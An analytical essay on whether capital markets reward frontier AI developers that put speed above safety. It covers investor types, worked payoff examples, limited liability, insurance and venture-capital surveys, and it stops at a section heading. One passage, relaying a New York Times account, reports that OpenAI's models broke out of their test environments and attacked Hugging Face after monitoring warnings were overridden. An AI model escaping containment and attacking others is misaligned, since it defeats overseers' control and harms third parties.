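# Do capital markets favour aggressive AI developers? Investors' appetite for risk, market selection and ownership

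## State the claim so that it can be tested

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI systems at or near the most capable level of the day. The specialised chips and very large data centres they need cost far more than founders can pay, so these companies either raise money from outside investors or belong to a larger company that does. They therefore depend on capital markets, through which savers and institutions supply companies with money in return for shares or debt. A common worry is that these markets may systematically favour developers that put speed above safety.

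An essay from a 2024 research fellowship, *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, gives the usual version of the argument, which is that executives know the dangers but investors would force them to chase profit anyway. The essay then questions this argument on the grounds that profit-seeking companies raise money more easily and go bankrupt less often only on average and over long periods, and that investors regularly fail to stop the companies they own from making ruinous decisions.

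### Who supplies the money

A single deal can bring in nearly every kind of investor. In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round (a sale of new shares to a group of investors) that valued the company at $852 billion. The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation* lists Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, which run venture capital funds, among the participants. A venture capital fund is a pool of outside money that managers invest in young companies for a fee and a share of the profits. Most of that money comes from limited partners, which are institutions such as pension funds and university endowments that don't run the fund.

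Institutional investors, which invest on behalf of others, also bought shares more directly. They included mutual fund managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money, such as Singapore's Temasek. Individuals put in about $3 billion through their banks. A group of banks also agreed to lend OpenAI up to about $4.7 billion on demand, though OpenAI had not drawn any of it. A lender earns interest but doesn't share in the gains if the company does very well, so it cares mainly about whether the company can repay.

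Strategic investors, companies that invest partly for business reasons, put in the largest sums. Here the reason is usually computing power. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, $35 billion of it subject to later conditions, and OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of capacity running on Amazon's own chips, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026). In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion respectively in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Such investors can profit from their sales to the developer even if its shares perform poorly.

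Philanthropic backers give or invest money for a purpose other than financial return. They matter most early on. OpenAI began as a charity, and askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and long-standing donor to AI safety research, among Anthropic's first backers. Their money soon becomes a small part of the total. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion.

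Public shareholders invest last, when a company first sells shares on a stock exchange in an initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic held its IPO in November 2026. It raised about $93.5 billion before fees, according to the final figure in Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). The company planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to buyers including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

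Founders and employees own shares from the start, and each new funding round shrinks their percentage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds 1.3% of the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). His stake is a poor measure of his power, because control rights (votes, board seats, vetoes) are separate from rights to profits. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the company's prospectus, the founders jointly vote one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Amazon and Google each own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, in non-voting shares.

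### What counts as aggressive

Aggressive development means choosing speed or capability over precaution when they conflict. The evidence for it has to be something a developer did on an occasion that outsiders can identify.

Shortened testing is one sign of aggressive development. In April 2025 The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed a Financial Times report that testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 but only days with its later model o3. OpenAI answered that automation had made testing more efficient, which is a reasonable explanation for the shorter time. The Financial Times also found that OpenAI had run the special tests it had promised for misuse, such as biological weapons development, only on older, less capable models. Efficiency explains that less well. Whether a developer ran the tests it promised is therefore a better measure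 than how long testing took.

Pressing ahead despite unresolved warnings also counts as aggressive. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, describes two employees who told OpenAI executives that nobody was properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously, and the account rests on employees and on messages that the newspaper saw. If the account is accurate, the case fits the definition closely, because a precaution openly conflicted with a release date and OpenAI chose the date. Employees' fears alone don't make a developer aggressive. When Mills (2026),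 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported the fears of more than two dozen sources, the companies had not yet released the models. Releasing them with the warnings unresolved would count as aggressive.

Developers also withdraw commitments. Voss (2026) notes in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties work on more capable models to safeguards, in February 2026. Voss also records that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) that August. Because a company's record will usually be mixed, the label "aggressive" fits decisions better than companies.

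Published policies are a poor proxy for conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored what developers had written about managing risk. On board committees with explicit responsibility for AI safety, OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored 90%, and no other developer scored above 25%. Yet by the New York Times account, OpenAI's executives put the release date first. Conduct is also hard to measure. Much safety testing still happens inside the developers, as Kumari noted in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, so outsiders depend on disclosures and leaks. A company with candid reports and talkative staff may look worse than a secretive one that behaves no better.

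Testing whether markets favour aggressive developers requires evidence of aggression other than success in raising money. Anthropic, for example, presents itself as the safety-first developer and has just completed the largest IPO in history. Someone convinced that markets favour aggression could reply that a company worth $1.5 trillion must have cut corners to get there. If the valuation is their only evidence, they have made the claim true by definition, because they would call whichever developer attracted the money aggressive, and no pattern of funding could count against the theory.

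The opposite shortcut, treating Anthropic as cautious because it professes caution, is no better. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company says it believes the market will reward trustworthy systems, and also says that continuous releases are inherent to staying at the frontier. The company released a new model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. The release was fast, and perhaps awkward, but it was aggressive only if the company set aside a precaution to keep to its schedule. Anyone testing the claim should therefore decide how aggressive each decision was before looking at who got funded.

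### Three links

The claim that capital markets favour aggressive developers joins three statements, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Appetite: investors differ in risk appetite, meaning how much uncertainty they accept for a given expected return.
2. Allocation: capital flows to, or stays with, aggressive developers.
3. Influence: capital changes what developers do.

Risk appetite is distinct from a belief about the odds. Two investors with the same tolerance for loss will bid differently for a developer if one thinks success is far more likely. Even if the claim about risk appetite is false and all investors are equally cautious, aggressive developers could still attract a lot of money because investors expect the fastest company to earn the most. Those investors could still press for more speed.

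Allocation can fail even when investors differ widely and shape the companies they own, because they may back cautious and aggressive developers alike. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is some sign that this is already happening. A company that sells computing power to two rivals has little reason to choose between them.

Influence can also fail, because investors with different appetites for risk might seek out the aggressive developers and then have no effect on them. The 2024 essay raises the possibility that developers have removed themselves from their investors' control, so that what investors want hardly matters. Anthropic's voting structure makes this plausible. In the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a columnist complained that public shareholders would have "zero voice" in running the company.

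Investors can allocate money by choosing among firms, or they can influence a firm they have already chosen. If they only allocate, no developer changes its behaviour, but the aggressive ones get more chips and staff and so make up more of the industry. A developer can also attract money for its caution and then become less cautious under pressure from investors, which would be influence without allocation towards aggressive firms. OpenAI's October 2024 funding round included a term that gave investors influence. They could take their money back if the company did not complete its conversion to a for-profit business within two years, according to Insider.gr's *OpenAI*. The term concerned OpenAI's legal form, so further evidence is needed to show that it affected any decision about testing or release.

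Investors can influence a developer without votes or contract terms. A developer that expects to need more money may act as it thinks future investors would like, even if nobody asks it to. This pressure probably varies between developers. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, though thezvi puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

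### Commercial risk and external harm

Investors may feel quite differently about commercial risk and external harm, though both are called risk. Commercial risk is the chance that the investment does badly. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlights the prospectus's warning that Anthropic's revenue rises and falls with use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and in default on its financing. Shareholders and lenders would bear that loss, and they accepted the chance of it in return for a share of the profits or for interest. External harm is damage that the company does not pay for and that falls on people who are neither owners nor customers.

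Limited liability helps to separate the risk to shareholders from the risk to everyone else. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so someone who bought an Anthropic share at the offer price of $83 can lose at most $83. If a company worth $1.5 trillion did $5 trillion of damage, and its victims took everything the shareholders had in it, at least $3.5 trillion would still fall on other people. The share price carries no information about the most extreme risk. As thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

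The company does bear part of the harm. Anthropic told prospective investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, including a rival's, could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). It also said people could sue it over harm its models cause (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). An investor who cares only about profit therefore has reason to want some safety work.

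*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition leads developers to prevent many ordinary kinds of accident, because doing so wins customers, but to neglect research into rare catastrophes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competitors build products on it. The competitors tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value that its safety work creates for the others.

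So an investor can welcome commercial risk and fear external harm. The clearest example is a universal owner, an investor so widely diversified that when one of its companies harms the economy, its other holdings lose value. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that the largest asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds own frontier AI alongside nearly every other large company in the world. Such a fund might be glad if a developer bet billions on an unproven product but alarmed if it skipped a test for cyberattacks.

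Company law allows some room for outsiders' interests. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the difference with the sale of Twitter. Directors of an ordinary company would have breached their duties by refusing so high an offer, even if they thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors. The form permits directors to be cautious and leaves them wide latitude in judging what benefits the public, so adopting it is not evidence of how a company behaves. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors would value Anthropic's shares less because it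 is a public benefit corporation.

### What would count as evidence

| Link | A finding that would support it | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Appetite | Investors who agree on a developer's chances still differ by type in how much they will pay for a riskier bet | Investors who agree on the chances pay much the same, whatever their type |
| Allocation | After aggressive decisions, developers raise money on better terms than rivals with similar revenue and models that held back | Funding follows revenue and model quality, and conduct makes no further difference |
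| Influence | Records show a developer dropping a precaution because an investor or a funding condition demanded it | Developers make the same safety decisions whether or not their investors have any power over them |

For allocation, it matters a great deal to compare a developer with similar rivals, because a change in its valuation may reflect the market as a whole. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI sought $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but by early November it had closed on a first $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Completes $11 Billion Portion Of Funding At $1.25 Trillion Value* ties the retreat to a general fall in AI shares and worries about spending on data centres. Investors also marked down Anthropic in the same weeks, from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*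 (2026). Without this context, OpenAI's lower valuation could be mistaken for punishment after a summer of security incidents. It was also 47% above the March valuation, a rise that could just as carelessly be cited as a reward for aggression.

The main alternative to the influence explanation is competition between developers. The people who described OpenAI's shortened testing to the Financial Times said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. They did not mention investors, and a developer owned entirely by its founders might have made the same choice.

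## Work out what each kind of investor gains from risk

Two investors with the same tolerance for risk can want a company to do opposite things because it pays them in different ways. It therefore makes sense to work out what each investor would receive in each outcome and weight those amounts by the outcomes' probabilities before considering the investor's tolerance for risk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a frontier developer must choose between two plans that cost the same. The cautious plan has a 30% chance of producing a firm worth $500 billion and a 70% chance of producing one worth $50 billion. The aggressive plan has a 20% chance of producing a firm worth $1,000 billion, a 79% chance of producing a worthless one, and a 1% chance of producing a worthless one that also does $5,000 billion of damage to outsiders.

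The cautious plan yields a firm worth $185 billion on average (0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 50), and the aggressive plan yields one worth $200 billion (0.2 × 1,000). The aggressive plan also causes $50 billion of expected external harm (0.01 × 5,000), which reduces its total value to $150 billion. Choosing the aggressive plan therefore gains the firm's owners $15 billion on average but leaves the world as a whole $35 billion worse off.

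### Shareholders and lenders

A diversified shareholder, with small stakes in hundreds of companies, can judge each plan by its average payoff, because if this developer fails, some other holding will probably do well. The shareholder therefore prefers the aggressive plan, which has the higher average. Limited liability lets the shareholder leave the $5,000 billion out of the calculation. But diversification only protects against risks specific to one company. If the developer tended to fail when the whole market slumped, the shareholder would value the aggressive plan at less than its average, and a 7.5% markdown would be enough to reverse the ranking.

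Now suppose the firm owes a bank $50 billion. Under the cautious plan the bank is always repaid in full, because the firm is worth $50 billion even in the bad outcome. Under the aggressive plan the bank is repaid only 20% of the time, so it gets $10 billion on average. The shareholders keep the rest, which averages $135 billion under the cautious plan (0.3 × 450) and $190 billion under the aggressive one (0.2 × 950). They now gain $55 billion on average from choosing the aggressive plan, up from $15 billion without the debt, and the extra $40 billion comes from the bank.

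Economists call this risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, compared it to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a tiny stake of his own. Shares in an indebted firm work like a call option, a right to buy something at a fixed price. The shareholders can "buy" the firm from its lenders by repaying the debt, or walk away if the firm is worth less than the debt. Jensen and Meckling considered two investments with the same average payoff, one of which has a much wider spread of outcomes. The wider spread makes the option more valuable, since the shareholders collect the better results and the lenders absorb the worse ones. Shareholders therefore gain by borrowing on the promise of a safe investment and then switching to a risky one.

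Shareholders can gain from the switch even when it lowers the firm's total value. If success under the aggressive plan were worth $800 billion instead of $1,000 billion, the whole firm would be worth $160 billion on average under that plan, compared with $185 billion under the cautious one. The shareholders of the indebted firm would still prefer the aggressive plan, because they would get $150 billion on average instead of $135 billion.

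Lenders can anticipate this. A bank that expects the aggressive plan will lend only $10 billion in return for a promise to repay $50 billion, so, as Jensen and Meckling point out, the owners bear the cost when they borrow. In the $800 billion version, owners who could bind themselves to the cautious plan would be $25 billion better off. This gives borrowers a reason to accept covenants, loan terms that restrict what the firm may do. People who might suffer external harm have no such protection, because they never negotiated with the firm and can't charge it more for being dangerous.

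The bank would also not always prefer the cautious plan. If it held collateral worth $50 billion, or felt sure that the government would rescue the firm, it would be indifferent between the plans. If the firm owed it more than $925 billion, it would prefer the aggressive plan. It would then judge the plans as an owner would, because it would collect everything the firm was worth under the cautious plan and nearly everything under the aggressive one.

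### Venture funds and suppliers

Suppose a venture capital fund had bought the whole developer for $100 billion and its manager took 20% of any gain above that price. The manager would make $24 billion on average under the cautious plan (0.3 × 20% of 400) and $36 billion under the aggressive one (0.2 × 20% of 900). The manager would earn nothing whether the firm ended up worth $50 billion or worthless, and so has no reason to value the $50 billion that the cautious plan preserves.

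The limited partners, who supplied the money, get the rest, which averages $161 billion under the cautious plan and $164 billion under the aggressive one, so they are nearly indifferent between the two. If success were worth $800 billion, the manager would still earn $4 billion more from the aggressive plan, but the limited partners would get $29 billion less.

Real funds hold many companies, and the incentive to take risk may be weaker if the manager's share depends on the fund's total profit. If the manager's other investments are already far in profit, each dollar lost on this one reduces the manager's share by 20 cents, so the manager ranks the plans as a shareholder would. Evidence is needed to establish how closely venture managers' behaviour fits this arithmetic.

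A strategic investor may care more about its sales to the developer than about its shares. In a hypothetical case, a chip maker owns 5% of the developer, and the aggressive plan raises the average value of that stake by $0.75 billion. If the plan also requires an extra $20 billion of its chips, and half of that is profit, the chip maker earns $10 billion before anyone knows whether the plan has worked. It would favour the cautious plan just as readily if that plan used more computing power.

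### Founders

A founder with nearly everything in one company would be hurt more by losing it all than helped by doubling their fortune. A common model has satisfaction rise with the square root of wealth, so that four times the money brings twice the satisfaction. The cautious plan then scores 11.66 (0.3 × √500 + 0.7 × √50), and squaring that score shows that the founder values the plan as much as a certain firm value of $136 billion. The aggressive plan scores 6.32, equivalent to a certain $40 billion. The founder therefore strongly prefers the cautious plan, even without counting external harm.

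The ranking changes if the founder diversifies. A founder who owns 2% of the firm and has more than about $28 billion elsewhere would prefer the aggressive plan, even with the same square-root utility. So would a founder with no other wealth who was optimistic enough to believe that the plan had a 40% chance of success. An outsider who saw only the choice couldn't tell whether it came from wealth, belief or a taste for risk. Founders may also care about control, reputation or the harm itself, so payoffs probably explain their choices less well than they explain a bank's.

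### Universal owners

According to universal-owner theory, the most diversified investors have a selfish reason to care about external harm. Suppose a pension fund owns 5% of the developer and 5% of every other company. If the developer is aggressive, the fund gains $0.75 billion on average from its stake in the developer. If all the damage falls on companies, the fund also loses $2.5 billion on average, so it would be $1.75 billion better off with a cautious developer.

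The fund prefers the aggressive plan if less than 30% of the damage reaches companies and the rest falls on households and governments. It would also prefer the plan if it held 5% of the developer but only 1% of everything else, because it would then lose at most $0.5 billion from the damage.

A universal owner also collects benefits that the developer fails to capture, such as higher profits at companies that use its models. If success under the aggressive plan added an extra $175 billion to the value of the other companies, the fund would be indifferent even if those companies bore all the damage. Above that amount, it would favour speed. It seems quite possible that AI's spillovers, if measured, would be that large, so diversification alone doesn't guarantee caution.

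If an asset manager runs the fund on the owner's behalf for a yearly fee of 0.1% of its assets, protecting that $1.75 billion earns the manager $1.75 million a year. That would pay for only a handful of people to argue with the developer.

Investors differ greatly in how good the aggressive plan must be before they prefer it. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and each threshold comes from changing one number while holding the others fixed.

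| Investor | Cautious plan | Aggressive plan | Prefers aggression if success is worth more than | Or if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund manager | 24 | 36 | 700 | 13.3% |
| Shareholder, firm owes $50bn | 135 | 190 | 725 | 14.2% |
| Diversified shareholder, no debt | 185 | 200 | 925 | 18.5% |
| Limited partners | 161 | 164 | 981 | 19.6% |
| Universal owner, all damage falls on its companies | 185 | 150 | 1,175 | 23.5% |
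| Undiversified founder (certain equivalent) | 136 | 40 | about 3,400 | 36.9% |
| Lender | 50 | 10 | never | never |

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) values an investment as its average return minus λ times its standard deviation, where λ is the investor's dislike of risk and the standard deviation measures how widely the outcomes spread. The standard deviation is about $206 billion for the cautious plan and $400 billion for the aggressive one, so even mild risk aversion, a λ above roughly 0.08, would make a shareholder in the debt-free firm prefer the cautious plan. But the formula counts only what the investor receives, unless someone adds the external harm.

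### Why extinction barely enters a share price

The shareholder's calculation doesn't change if human extinction replaces the $5,000 billion of damage, because the firm was already worthless in that 1% of cases. If extinction instead took one percentage point away from the chance of success, the aggressive plan's average would fall from $200 billion to $190 billion, the same as if ordinary bankruptcy became one point more likely.

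Investors usually guard against a disaster by buying something that pays out when it happens, such as insurance or a bet against a company's shares. The price of that protection reflects how likely and how harmful they think the disaster is. Nobody could collect on a hedge against extinction, so investors have no financial reason to buy one.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, set this out formally. The price of a future payment Y is the average of M × Y over all possible futures, where M is the weight that investors give to having money in each future. M is zero after extinction, so those futures add nothing to the price of any asset. If two assets pay out on the same date, such as claims on the 2040 profits of an AI developer and a supermarket, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect in the futures where they survive, so comparing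 the prices can't reveal the probability of extinction.

Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, derives a small effect on relative prices by a different route. In this model, AI shares sell at a premium because they pay well if AI takes away the typical household's income. If more of those AI breakthroughs end in extinction, fewer leave anyone alive to be paid, so the premium shrinks. This is consistent with the formula above, because the mix of surviving futures has changed. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper, and one of its other propositions is wrong, according to its human-written preface, but the proof of this result is two lines long and easy to check.

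Extinction risk could show up more clearly in interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that people have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or become much richer soon, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. Either belief should therefore raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). In a forum version of the argument, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real rates that either transformative AI was far off or markets were badly wrong. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth isn't a single thing.

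Bond yields have so far moved in the opposite direction from the simple prediction. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. In their simplest model, this could mean that investors expected slower consumption growth, or that they cut their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or an abundance so complete that money stops mattering, and bond prices can't separate the two. Other explanations fit as well, such as AI gains going to rich households that save a lot.

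If markets did recognise the danger, a universal owner would have more at stake than anyone else in the example. A 1% chance that no long-dated asset ever pays would cut the value of all such assets by about 1%, or $10 billion on a $1,000 billion portfolio. That is far more than the $0.75 billion that a 5% stake in the developer gains from aggression, but the loss would be spread over every share the fund owned rather than concentrated in the developer's.

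Society might value safety far more than investors do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who cares about everyone's consumption. The planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even an almost negligible long-run risk of extinction, especially if the planner is patient and AI growth is fast.

### Making the developer pay for harm

Making the firm liable, the obvious remedy, would achieve nothing in the example as it stands, because the firm is worthless when the harm occurs and its victims could collect nothing from it.

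Suppose instead that disaster strikes a firm that has already succeeded. The aggressive plan now has a 19% chance of clean success and a 1% chance of success followed by $5,000 billion of damage. In the second case, the victims take the firm's entire $1,000 billion. This lowers the plan's average value to shareholders from $200 billion to $190 billion, which is still more than the cautious plan's $185 billion. Liability works much better if the same expected harm comes from smaller, more frequent accidents. If the firm did $500 billion of damage in half of the cases where it succeeded, it could pay in full. The plan's average value would fall to $150 billion, and shareholders would prefer the cautious plan.

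*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses firms and people too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Such firms take up dangerous activities too often and take too little care when they do. For example, a $3 billion precaution might cut the chance of the $5,000 billion disaster from 1% to 0.8%. On average, it would save the victims $10 billion but the successful firm only $2 billion, because the firm can't lose more than $1,000 billion. The firm would therefore go without the precaution.

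That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the care the law requires pays nothing. Spending $3 billion on the precaution would then remove $10 billion of expected liability, so the firm would buy it. But the firm would still choose the aggressive plan, since it would no longer pay for the remaining 0.8%. Shavell notes that negligence rules give firms a stronger incentive to take care but don't deter careful firms from doing too much of a dangerous activity.

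Having few assets can occasionally lead a firm to take too much care rather than too little. Precautions cost less to a firm that expects to go bankrupt anyway, because victims could otherwise have claimed the money it spends on them. According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, this can produce excessive care only where precautions make an accident less likely, not where they only limit the damage. The effect also weakens as accidents become rarer, so it gives little reason to expect extra care against catastrophes.

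*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also considers the owners' wish to keep the firm alive. Owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If lawsuits are the main threat to the firm, the prospect of this loss makes it more careful. If running out of money is the main threat, every dollar spent on safety brings failure closer, and care can fall below even what Shavell's model predicts. For a developer with a 79% chance of commercial failure and a 1% chance of disaster, running out of money is plainly the main threat.

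The same article used mid-2025 finances to assess which AI companies a $20 billion claim would bankrupt. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily have paid. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not have, and OpenAI's position was unclear. The article concluded that inability to pay is not the main problem at the largest developers. But it chose $20 billion because that is roughly the most commercial insurers will cover, and a $5 trillion claim would have exceeded the net assets of any of these companies.

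Courts or legislators could instead make shareholders pay beyond what they invested. This would certainly change their ranking, but it would also scare off small investors, since someone with 0.001% of the developer, a stake worth about $2 million on average, could owe $50 million. Jensen and Meckling argue that limited liability shifts risk without removing it. Lenders accept it in return for higher interest, because that costs less than having every shareholder keep track of every other shareholder's wealth. This is a good defence of limited liability towards lenders, but a much weaker one towards bystanders, because they receive no interest in return for the risk.

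### When insurance helps

A fair price for full insurance against the disaster, equal to the average payout, would be $50 billion. A firm that cares only about its average profit won't buy it voluntarily, because most of the money would cover losses it would never have to pay. Shavell therefore considers making insurance compulsory. In the original example, compulsory insurance lowers the aggressive plan's value to shareholders from $200 billion to $150 billion, so they switch to the cautious plan.

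The fund manager still prefers the aggressive plan under compulsory insurance. If the limited partners put in another $50 billion for the premium, the manager's 20% applies to gains above $150 billion, which still gives the manager $34 billion on average from aggression against $24 billion from caution. The limited partners' own average from aggression falls to $116 billion, against $161 billion from caution. They would therefore clearly prefer the cautious plan, while the manager, who makes the decisions, would gain more from the aggressive one.

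Insurers also could not sell enough cover. The premium must exceed $15 billion to reverse the shareholder's ranking, which at a 1% risk means cover of more than $1,500 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1,100 billion.

Even unlimited cover would reduce risk only if insurers could see what the firm was doing. Shavell shows that compulsory full insurance leads firms to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe precautions and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, firms take no care, because the insurer pays for everything and the premium stays the same whatever the firm does. An insurer can check that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device much more easily than it can judge how well the plant trains its operators. Similarly, it could probably check easily whether an AI developer had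 run a promised test, but would find it harder to tell whether the staff took the results seriously.

Supporters of market-based governance want to use this kind of pressure more widely. Tomei and colleagues describe four ways to do so: insurers charge more for risky conduct, auditors check companies' claims, large customers refuse to buy products that fall short of a standard, and investors investigate companies before investing. Supporters like this approach because companies comply to save money, without waiting for a regulator to catch them. For example, when insurers raised premiums on commercial property in disaster-prone areas, owners put on new roofs.

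The analogy is limited because a new roof protects its owner's building, whereas the developer in the example would be paying mostly to protect other people. Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets alone can adequately protect society, and their scheme depends on developers disclosing standard information about their systems. They also list obstacles to insuring AI. Insurers can't easily see why a model behaves as it does, courts haven't settled who is liable, and a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from many industries at once.

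Insurers don't always use the information they have, either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. It also finds that existing policies leave catastrophic AI losses largely uncovered, because they exclude events such as failures of critical infrastructure and cap the payout on each claim. The article recommends requiring only a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. It also recommends barring them from using pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because the risk would then stay within the company.

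At a 1% risk, a fair premium for $20 billion of cover is only $0.2 billion, too little to change any investor's ranking of the two plans. If mandatory insurance made developers safer, it would do so because the insurer inspected them, funded safety research, and could stop a developer from operating by refusing to cover it.

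## Measure how investors differ in practice

Outsiders can see what an investor pays for a risky company, but they cannot tell how much of that price reflects the investor's appetite for risk rather than their estimate of the company's chances.

Two investors might both value a developer at $160 billion for different reasons. Suppose the developer will be worth $1,000 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The first investor thinks it has a 16% chance of success and doesn't mind uncertainty. The second thinks it has a 20% chance, which gives an expected value of $200 billion, but subtracts $40 billion for uncertainty, a tenth of the standard deviation. To tell them apart, someone would have to offer them a bet whose odds they agree on. For a coin toss that paid $1,000 billion on heads, the first would pay $500 billion and the second $450 billion.

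Investors almost never agree on the odds of a real investment, and frontier AI is probably one of the worst cases, since informed people disagree enormously about what the technology will be worth. Optimism about the technology is therefore what researchers are most likely to mistake for risk appetite. Each of the usual measures of risk appetite has other weaknesses.

| Measure | What it records | What else could explain the result |
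|---|---|---|
| Surveys | The return investors say they require | How often they expect companies to fail |
| Contract terms | The protections an investor obtains | Bargaining power, or a need for ready cash |
| Funding a failing company | How long an investor waits before giving up | Belief that the company will recover, or reluctance to admit a loss |
| Portfolio choices | How much money goes into risky assets | Skill, access to good funds, or the investor's other income |
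| Shareholder votes | Support for a proposal that asks for caution | The proposal's wording, its sponsor, or loyalty to management |

### What venture capitalists ask for

*How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. Those who set a target rate of return required 31% a year on average. Private equity investors, who mostly buy established companies, had asked for 20% to 25% in an earlier survey. Venture capitalists who set a target multiple wanted 5.5 times their money back on average. The average was 7.5 times for early-stage investors and 3.2 times for late-stage investors.

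The gap between early-stage and late-stage investors' return targets may mostly reflect how often they expect to fail, rather than a difference in their appetite for risk. Gompers and colleagues suggest that early-stage investors may be quoting the return they would get if the company succeeded. Suppose an early-stage investor expects one company in five to succeed and a late-stage investor expects slightly under half to. Both targets then come to about 1.5 times the money invested, averaged over successes and failures.

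The survey also asked how investors allow for risk. Venture capitalists seem to worry about company-specific risk as well as market-wide slumps, although diversified investors should worry only about the latter. About 64% of firms adjusted their targets for an investment's riskiness, but only 5% gave more weight to market-wide risk, while 14% gave more weight to company-specific risk. Another 78% either made no adjustment or treated all risk alike. This is some evidence against the view that venture funds are indifferent to any single failure. However, investors may also raise their targets to offset founders' optimistic forecasts; they reported that fewer than 30% of their companies met projections.

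One set of questions came close to separating investors' beliefs from their behaviour. More than 90% of respondents thought unicorns, private companies valued above $1 billion, were overvalued. Those who had invested in a unicorn were just as likely to think so as those who hadn't. Buying shares in a highly valued company is therefore weak evidence that the buyer thinks such companies are worth the price. But these investors may have bought early, at a low price, or thought their own unicorn was an exception.

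The sample leans towards successful firms. Response rates ran from 37% among alumni of Chicago's business school to 4% among names taken from a commercial database, and 38 of the 50 most active firms took part. The median respondent said the firm's previous fund had performed in the top quarter. Either the survey reached an unusually good group or venture capitalists overstate their own performance. If they overstate it, their stated forecasts are a poor guide to their beliefs.

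### How long investors stay with a failing company

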